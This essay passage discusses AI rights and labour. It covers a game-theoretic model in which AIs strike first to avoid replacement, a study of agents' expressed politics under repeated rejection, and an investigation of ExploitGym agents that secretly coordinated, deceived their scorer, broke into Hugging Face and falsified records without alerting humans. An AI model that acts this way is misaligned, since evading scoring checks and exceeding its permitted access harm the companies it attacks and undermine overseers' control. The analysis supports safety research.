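Rodin thinks employers might free robots to restore their profits. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) support a similar step for a different reason. They argue that people would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. It concerns AIs that can plan, are roughly as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with ours. It leaves out much weaker systems because people could switch them off, and much stronger ones because they might not need to bargain.

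Formal models of conflict between people and autonomous machines are rare, according to *From Conflict to Coexistence*. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement with 80 per cent overlap. The owner therefore has a reason to replace it. The AI can work this out, so it has a reason to strike first. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side either attacks, trying to disable the other for good, or leaves the other alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

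| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the other side's resources, that fighting destroys a great deal, and that attacking is better than having to defend.

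Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect the humans to switch them off. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. If the law stopped the worst treatment but humans still exploited the AIs, AIs who obeyed might get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AIs would then prefer obeying to a war that would bring them 1,000, and the humans would prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But if the humans stopped exploiting them, the AIs would gain by attacking.

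Even this uneasy peace depends on the figures. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work. The humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs from attacking, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting the AIs at all. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the AIs would trust the humans to respect a right that required such a large sacrifice.

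A contract not to attack would be useless too, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue. Salib and Goldstein rely on small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, and the stakes are small enough for an ordinary court to enforce the contract. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have 5,001, more than it could gain by attacking.

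| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

The AIs now do best by trading if the humans trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains stable, because the AIs still do better by fighting back if the humans attack. Game theorists call such a game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other to stay at his post.

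The AIs would need less trust in humans if they expected to earn more from trade. If trade would bring them a total of 5,001, they should trade only if they are at least 99.9 per cent sure that the humans will too. At 6,000 they need to be 50 per cent sure, and at 14,000 only 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be enormous in the long run, and argue that passing a law on AI rights would itself give the AIs evidence that people meant to trade.

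Trade may not last long enough to win, however. Their simple model values an exchange in the distant future as much as one today, and they say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges before trade won. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total cannot exceed 3,000, which is too little for trade to win however long it lasts. The break-even rate is 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, that equals about a 20 per cent chance each year that trade will end. Larger exchanges would let trade win despite a higher chance of its ending, but two sides that both expected rapid change might still prefer to attack.

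A known end date would be worse, because an AI that knew when people would have nothing left to sell could plan to attack just before then. Humans, foreseeing this, would attack a little earlier, and repeating this reasoning could move the first attack all the way back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that the peace they propose requires a game with no fixed last round.

They therefore have to explain why AIs would keep wanting human work even after becoming better at every job, and they do so with the economist's idea of comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant, Betty, $300 to do it, even though Betty is slower. Likewise, an AI that cared only about discovering prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing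 power to find primes.

The example shows why some trade could happen, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on the proceeds. Betty can't charge more than the $500 that Alice would lose by doing the return herself. If Alice could do it in eighteen seconds, Betty could charge at most $5. Salib and Goldstein argue that more capable AIs will generally gain more from handing over chores, because their time or computing power will be worth more. This holds only if they improve at their favourite work faster than at the chores, since an AI that became ten times better at both would pay no more than before.

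Which resource is scarce also matters. People don't need computer chips to stay alive, so an AI short of chips could hire people without losing anything it valued. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being among each other's best customers. These cases may also be a poor guide to relations between humans and autonomous machines, because none of these groups expected the other to become far more capable within a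 few years.

The model also has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". The humans who own AI companies would lose valuable property if the law freed their machines, while the gains from trade might go to other people. A human worker might gain nothing from a vaccine contract and then lose a job to the AI that signed it. Salib and Goldstein accept that companies won't grant these rights voluntarily, so a legislature would have to overrule some of the people the model treats as a single player.

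Salib and Goldstein's proposal to make AI safer by letting AIs own property and make contracts would not lead them to oppose capitalism. An AI that could make contracts but owned no computers would be close to Marx's doubly free worker. It would keep the peace because it expected to profit from property and contracts, so it would want the courts that enforce them to survive. It might still have grievances, since Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. But it could object to those limits without opposing capitalism, as a business owner can object to regulations.

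### Machines on the workers' side

Villarreal expects that machines able to do any human job would make human workers poorer. The machines would not sleep and would need electricity instead of food, so if they were cheap to run, people competing with them would have to accept longer hours and lower wages. He also expects companies and governments to use talking machines to influence millions of people at once, at a time when unions are weak. He therefore thinks workers would need "a proletarian artificial subject" of their own. It would help them see themselves as part of a movement, as the socialist parties' many clubs and associations did for their members before 1914.

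In a socialist economy, Villarreal would let such machines take part in life outside work, helping with housework and people's hobbies. A machine that knew only its firm might choose a production method that poisoned the water supply, because it would have no experience of what that meant for the people who drank it. He concedes that human workers have often gone along with pollution even though they drink the water too. But people could give a machine a character that would make it refuse to take part. He imagines them writing stories or poems to serve as a machine's first memories.

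The machine would then oppose capital, but only because somebody had made it do so. An employer could give the same model a different character and use it to break strikes. The workers' machine would be more like a union newspaper than a fellow member, and it might not be dependable. *Inhuman Power* argues that even open-source software mostly benefits large companies, which get free programming from it and use it to attract users to their platforms. A union that ran its AI on one of those platforms could lose access to it in the middle of a dispute.

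A real alliance would require machines to have ends of their own and some interest in common with people. Suppose a job is worth £150 a week to an employer, a person needs £120 to live on, and a wage-earning machine needs £40 for upkeep. If the machine accepts £40, the person is out of work. A minimum wage of £120 for both would let the person compete and leave the machine £80 a week to spend on its own ends.

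Human unions have demanded equal pay for newcomers before. In the First World War, British engineering unions insisted that women who took over men's jobs get the men's rate, largely to protect that rate for when the men came back. The same motive would limit an alliance with machines. If people and machines were paid the same, employers would hire whichever did the job better, and the other would then have a reason to offer to work for less. A common rate would unite the two groups only while there was work for both, for instance where machines did the planning and people did the repairs.

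A limit on working hours might unite human and machine workers better. A machine that runs day and night fills three eight-hour shifts. If the law allowed it only one, people could work the other two. The machine would have sixteen hours a day to itself, though it would have to pay for its electricity. That time would matter to it only if it had goals outside its job, such as looking for prime numbers. There is a loose precedent in *Capital*, where Marx wrote that white workers in America could not free themselves while black workers were slaves, and called the campaign for an eight-hour day the first fruit of the Civil War.

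Common ownership would remove the competition, at least for the people. If the joiners in a furniture workshop owned their machine together, and it took over half their work, they could halve their hours without anyone losing a job. The machine might have more freedom than in a capitalist firm, as Villarreal hopes. But the joiners would still own it, set its tasks and be able to switch it off, so a machine that objected to having an owner would still have reason to object.

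## What experiments and incidents with AI agents show

The arguments so far have mostly concerned machines that nobody has built, but since 2026 there has also been some evidence from real AI agents. In one experiment, researchers gave agents tedious work and then asked for their political opinions. In an incident that summer, hundreds of agents that should have been working separately organised themselves and broke into another company's computers.

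### Worker C

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) tested whether an agent's job affects the views it expresses. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and gave it a technical document to summarise according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, varying four factors between sessions.

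| | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager soon accepts the summary and gives specific feedback, or rejects adequate summaries for five or six rounds without explaining why |
| Pay | Equal, unequal according to performance, unequal according to a coin toss, or higher for a system that a human operates |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Threat | None, or a warning that weak performers may be "shut down and replaced" |

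These make 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Because the experiment included every combination, half of the agents with repeated rejections had a pleasant manager and half had a curt one, so a difference between these agents and the rest can't be due to the manager's tone.

At the end, each agent answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7 about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy, and what AI companies owe their models. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience. Nobody had given them any political instructions.

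In all three models, agents that had gone through repeated rejections expressed less faith in the system. The biggest change was in how far they agreed that society needs radical restructuring. Claude also became more critical of inequality, more favourable to redistribution and unions, and readier to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT and Gemini did not. In the tweets and articles, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most clearly set the rejected agents apart. (A word can be distinctive without being common, so this doesn't mean that most of them called for a union.)

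Pay and treatment made no big difference, which surprised the researchers and counts against reading the answers as a sign of a real grievance. Among human workers, a pay gap decided by a coin toss or a threat of dismissal would cause trouble. If the agents had a stake in their own survival, the threat of shutdown ought to have mattered more than some extra editing. But they may not have believed the threat, and they had no way to spend the credits they were paid in.

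Alternatively, the work may have had the most influence simply because it took up the most text. A language model's answers depend on the text in its context, and five or six rounds of rejection and rewriting fill much of a session, while a coin toss takes a sentence or two.

"Overwork" is also an imprecise name for what happened to these agents, because they did more work than the others, had a longer session and got worse feedback. Another group given helpful comments over six rounds would have shown which of these mattered. If that group had stayed content, the cause would be arbitrary rejection rather than the amount of work.

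### What an effect of 0.6 means

The average answer moved by about 0.1 to 0.3 points, or 2 to 5 per cent of the scale's six-point range.

Hall and colleagues give more weight to Cohen's *d*, a standardised effect size. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The largest effect in the study was a fall in Claude's faith in the system, with a *d* of −0.6.

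If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of this size means the average rejected agent expressed less faith in the system than about 73 per cent of the other agents. In a random pair with one agent from each group, the rejected agent would express less faith about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the work had no effect.

A shift of 0.3 of a point can give a *d* of 0.6 if the standard deviation is only half a point. If people's answers to the same questions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift would give a *d* of 0.2, which is small. Copies of one model tend to answer alike, so even a slight shift can give a fairly large *d*. With this many sessions, an effect of 0.6 is very unlikely to be chance, but the answers still moved only slightly.

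The researchers call their estimates conservative because the treatment was mild. A few unexplained rejections are mild compared with a year on an assembly line, but they made up most of the experience Worker C had to draw on, whereas a human worker can weigh a bad afternoon against the rest of a life. A longer ordeal may therefore not have a proportionally larger effect.

### Notes to a successor

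An owner could deal with a disaffected agent by starting a new one, unless the old agent's saved notes passed on its attitude. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. They then gave the notes to new agents, all doing the easy version of the job.

New agents that read notes from agents whose work had been rejected also expressed less faith in the system, on average, even though their own manager had accepted their work quickly. The notes nearly always described what the work had been like and rarely mentioned politics.

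In one note to "Future Worker C", Gemini wrote of "the feeling of having no voice" and recommended looking for some way to appeal. It advised the next worker to control its frustration and do the task as given if there was none. By the definitions used here, the note is a complaint.

The result still matters for organisation among agents, because the notes served as a kind of memory and changed what the next agent said. However, the agents wrote them because they were asked to. An owner could delete such a file, but the researchers doubt owners will read it, since agents write these files for each other. They add that heavy filtering might remove useful lessons along with the complaints.

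A reader who commented on *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* in Imas's newsletter thought this was the important finding, regardless of the politics. That seems right, because a file that nobody checks could pass on a habit of skipping safety tests as easily as a negative view of management.

### A role learned from people

The same reader also offered the most likely explanation of the survey results. Class consciousness in people depends on material interests, a body and the need for a wage, none of which Worker C had. Its session resembled many stories about frustrated workers and bad managers, and Worker C completed the pattern.

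This role-play explanation resembles Villarreal's account of the Bing chatbot. Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but the text of a session can still lead it to answer as other characters.

Hall and his colleagues had expected something like this. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that the models had learned from many complaints about late capitalism on Reddit. The team suspected that thankless work would lead an agent to draw on them. Hall said the overworked agents took on the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism. The researchers write in their original post that they are not claiming the agents are conscious.

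Much of the published criticism is therefore about how other people used the study. The American Minvra's *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist* (2026) criticises commentators for sensationalising a narrow simulation to suggest that exploitation produces Marxist consciousness even in machines.

Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute, goes further in The Wire, writing that the models have no political agency and only reflect the human debates in their training data. A model trained on management literature and free-market economics might praise productivity instead. He says a chatbot that criticises exploitation no more believes in Marxism than a calculator believes in arithmetic. He also points out that the study does not appear to have been peer reviewed, and that Marxism, as a theory of accumulation, crises and historical change, goes well beyond complaints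 about overwork.

He is right about the label, because the survey's six topics did not include who should own the means of production. GPT's and Gemini's answers showed only a slight loss of faith in the system, which people of every political persuasion can experience.

The comparison to a calculator works less well, because a calculator gives the same answer however often its user rejects it. Maitra explains where the agents' words came from, but the experiment was about why some agents used them more than others. He also assumes that the models have no political agency without arguing for this from the results, and the survey answers would look the same whether or not he is right.

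Another possibility is that the agents were giving the answers the researchers seemed to want. Hall and colleagues found clear signs in the agents' writing that some knew they were in a study. The newsletter reader suspected that the agents could tell from the survey itself, because employers rarely ask workers at the end of a shift whether society needs radical restructuring.

People also behave oddly when they know they are in an experiment. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne described trying to find a task so meaningless that volunteers would refuse to go on. He had them do page after page of pointless sums and tear up each page when they finished it. They kept going for hours because they assumed the experiment had a purpose, and they hid any annoyance they felt. A model that recognises a study of overwork may show more or less annoyance than it would in an ordinary job, so nobody can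 say whether such studies overstate or understate how much annoyance models would normally show.

Some fairly cheap tests would help separate these explanations. Researchers could have an agent read the record of another agent's bad session. If reading about the rejections had the same effect as receiving them, the agent's own experience would not be needed to explain the result. They could also tell the agent that it is a monk who copies manuscripts as a spiritual discipline. If the agent is playing a role, it might then respond patiently to the same six rounds. To look for a lasting preference, they could leave out the survey and let the agent choose whether to take another job from the same manager. The published study includes none of these tests.

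### Opinions and conduct

Even sincere opinions may not affect behaviour. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these businesses would accept Chinese guests, over 90 per cent of those that replied said no.

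The overwork study measured only the equivalent of those replies. No agent had a chance to strike, and the researchers did not report whether the rejected agents did their work any worse. They think agents that consider a system unfair may be more likely to shirk or even sabotage their tasks, and said they planned to investigate. In June 2026 Hall told Gilson that the attitudes had yet to be connected to behaviour. He gave the example of an agent that summarises the news for its user every day and might start to slant the summaries.

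A slanted summary would matter to the user, but it need not be resistance. The researchers also mention agents that decide insurance claims. Suppose such an agent approved more claims after a morning of tedious work because it had started writing in the voice of someone who distrusts big companies. The insurer would lose money, even though the agent wasn't trying to oppose it.

Other work from Hall's laboratory suggests that what a model says about a practice is a poor guide to whether it will engage in it. In *Things Are Getting Stranger*, Jessica Persano describes an earlier finding about p-hacking, which means analysing data in different ways until a result looks publishable. Models refuse when openly asked to do it, but comply at once when the request describes the same work as legitimate exploration. She has begun to test whether they also behave differently when they think they are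 being observed. Similarly, an agent that supports unions in a survey might process the payroll for a team of strike-breakers without objecting.

Generalising from one model to others is also risky. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes simulated societies of agents that discussed two questions of economic policy, with all the agents in a society running on the same model. The same procedure produced agreement with some models and lasting or growing division with others. The paper warns that a study of one model may mistake that model's own tendencies for a feature of the process under study. Its own findings are limited because each experiment was run only three to five times.

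Hall and his colleagues tested three models, and only the loss of faith in the system appeared in all of them. They found the increased support for unions and redistribution in Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released several successors, which may react differently.

### The message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. After some of them attacked Hugging Face, the online library of AI models, OpenAI let in three investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and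 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises are unintentionally impossible. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used, and one began to leave messages there. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. Over the next five days, about 1,200 took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

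The agents soon found a way to work out any flag without doing the exercise, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer seems to have made no such check. The agents spent days trying to deceive it or find out how it worked, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find clues there.

These agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

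| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent gave them the job or they were sharing out work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
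| To help other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons concerns workload, treatment or having an owner. The investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail, and none of the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI was specifically about grievances. A few discontented agents could therefore have escaped notice. But the investigators did ask why the agents acted as they did, so a grievance that motivated hundreds of them would probably have shown up.

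The agents were well organised. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. They developed rules for putting a job on hold and for vetoing a plan, and some began to sign their messages after a case of mistaken identity. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a sprawling hierarchy. But agents sometimes undid each other's work or ignored a hold.

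Some agents also took risks for the others. Certain experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for volunteers that were near the end of their run, or that had already seen their flag and expected to fail. One agent received permission to run such an experiment if it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games. Another had much of its budget left and was reluctant until it concluded that it had almost no chance of success anyway.

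### Organisation without a labour grievance

The incident is most relevant to one of the four conditions for effective resistance, the means to act together. OpenAI had given the agents no channel for talking to each other, but they found one, so withholding a channel is evidently not enough to keep workers apart.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free riders among the agents, most of which readily shared their discoveries. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same research model, so this behaviour fits Shulman's expectation that copies with the same motives will cooperate. But many of the agents that made sacrifices thought they had already failed, so they had less to lose than human strikers usually do. One agent that had proposed a series of risky experiments called off its own shortly before finishing its task, because it judged that the risk to its score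 outweighed the benefit.

None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. One would expect such uniform silence from near-identical workers.

Still, the agents were not resisting their own subordination, because they broke OpenAI's rules to reach the target OpenAI had set. Students who break into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked are also organised and disobedient, but they want the marks. In the investigators' account, the agents did not withhold work or make demands, and they did far more than anyone had asked of them.

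The agents' deception resembled an old form of workers' resistance, but its aim was different. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor complained in 1911 that workers deliberately went slowly so that their employers would not learn how fast they could go and cut the rate for each piece. The agents also tried to mislead the system that judged them, and about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined contained small falsifications. But their deception was aimed at passing the test, rather than at getting something for themselves, as Taylor's workers did when they sought more pay for less effort.

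Of the agents' behavior in the incident, helping one another came closest to a goal of their own. One agent observed that its task did not tell the agents to help each other, and much of the help did not benefit the agent that gave it. Even the helping may have come from their owner, because one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Most of the help also went towards beating the scorer.

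Some agents refused to go along with their fellow agents. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person from a compromised system, and the agent that had suggested it gave way. OpenAI would have welcomed these refusals, but they were rare. Most agents with misgivings carried on, including one that recognised the attack as out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it."

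Role-play could explain this behaviour too. Like Worker C's talk of unions, the agents' talk of sacrifice presumably comes from human writing and is weak evidence that they felt loss or loyalty. But the break-in happened even if the agents were playing a role.

The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. Many of the records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught it making errors, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They warn that it may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' activities were, and they could not rule out that it lied.

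The agents seriously disrupted OpenAI's work. Axios reports that the company slowed the development of its most advanced models while it improved its safeguards. A work stoppage by easily replaced agents would normally cause less disruption, but these agents did not try to use the disruption to bargain for anything. OpenAI deactivated the research model that most of them ran on.

The impossible exercises were the closest thing to bad treatment in the incident, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those exercises. Agents in the overwork study also faced demands they could not satisfy. But resentment is not necessary to explain the cheating, because an agent that is determined to pass and cannot do so honestly has only dishonest methods left. Researchers could test for resentment by treating some agents badly, then giving all the agents an easy task and a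 way to contact each other. If the badly treated agents still organised against their owner more often than the others, the wish for a good score would not explain the difference.
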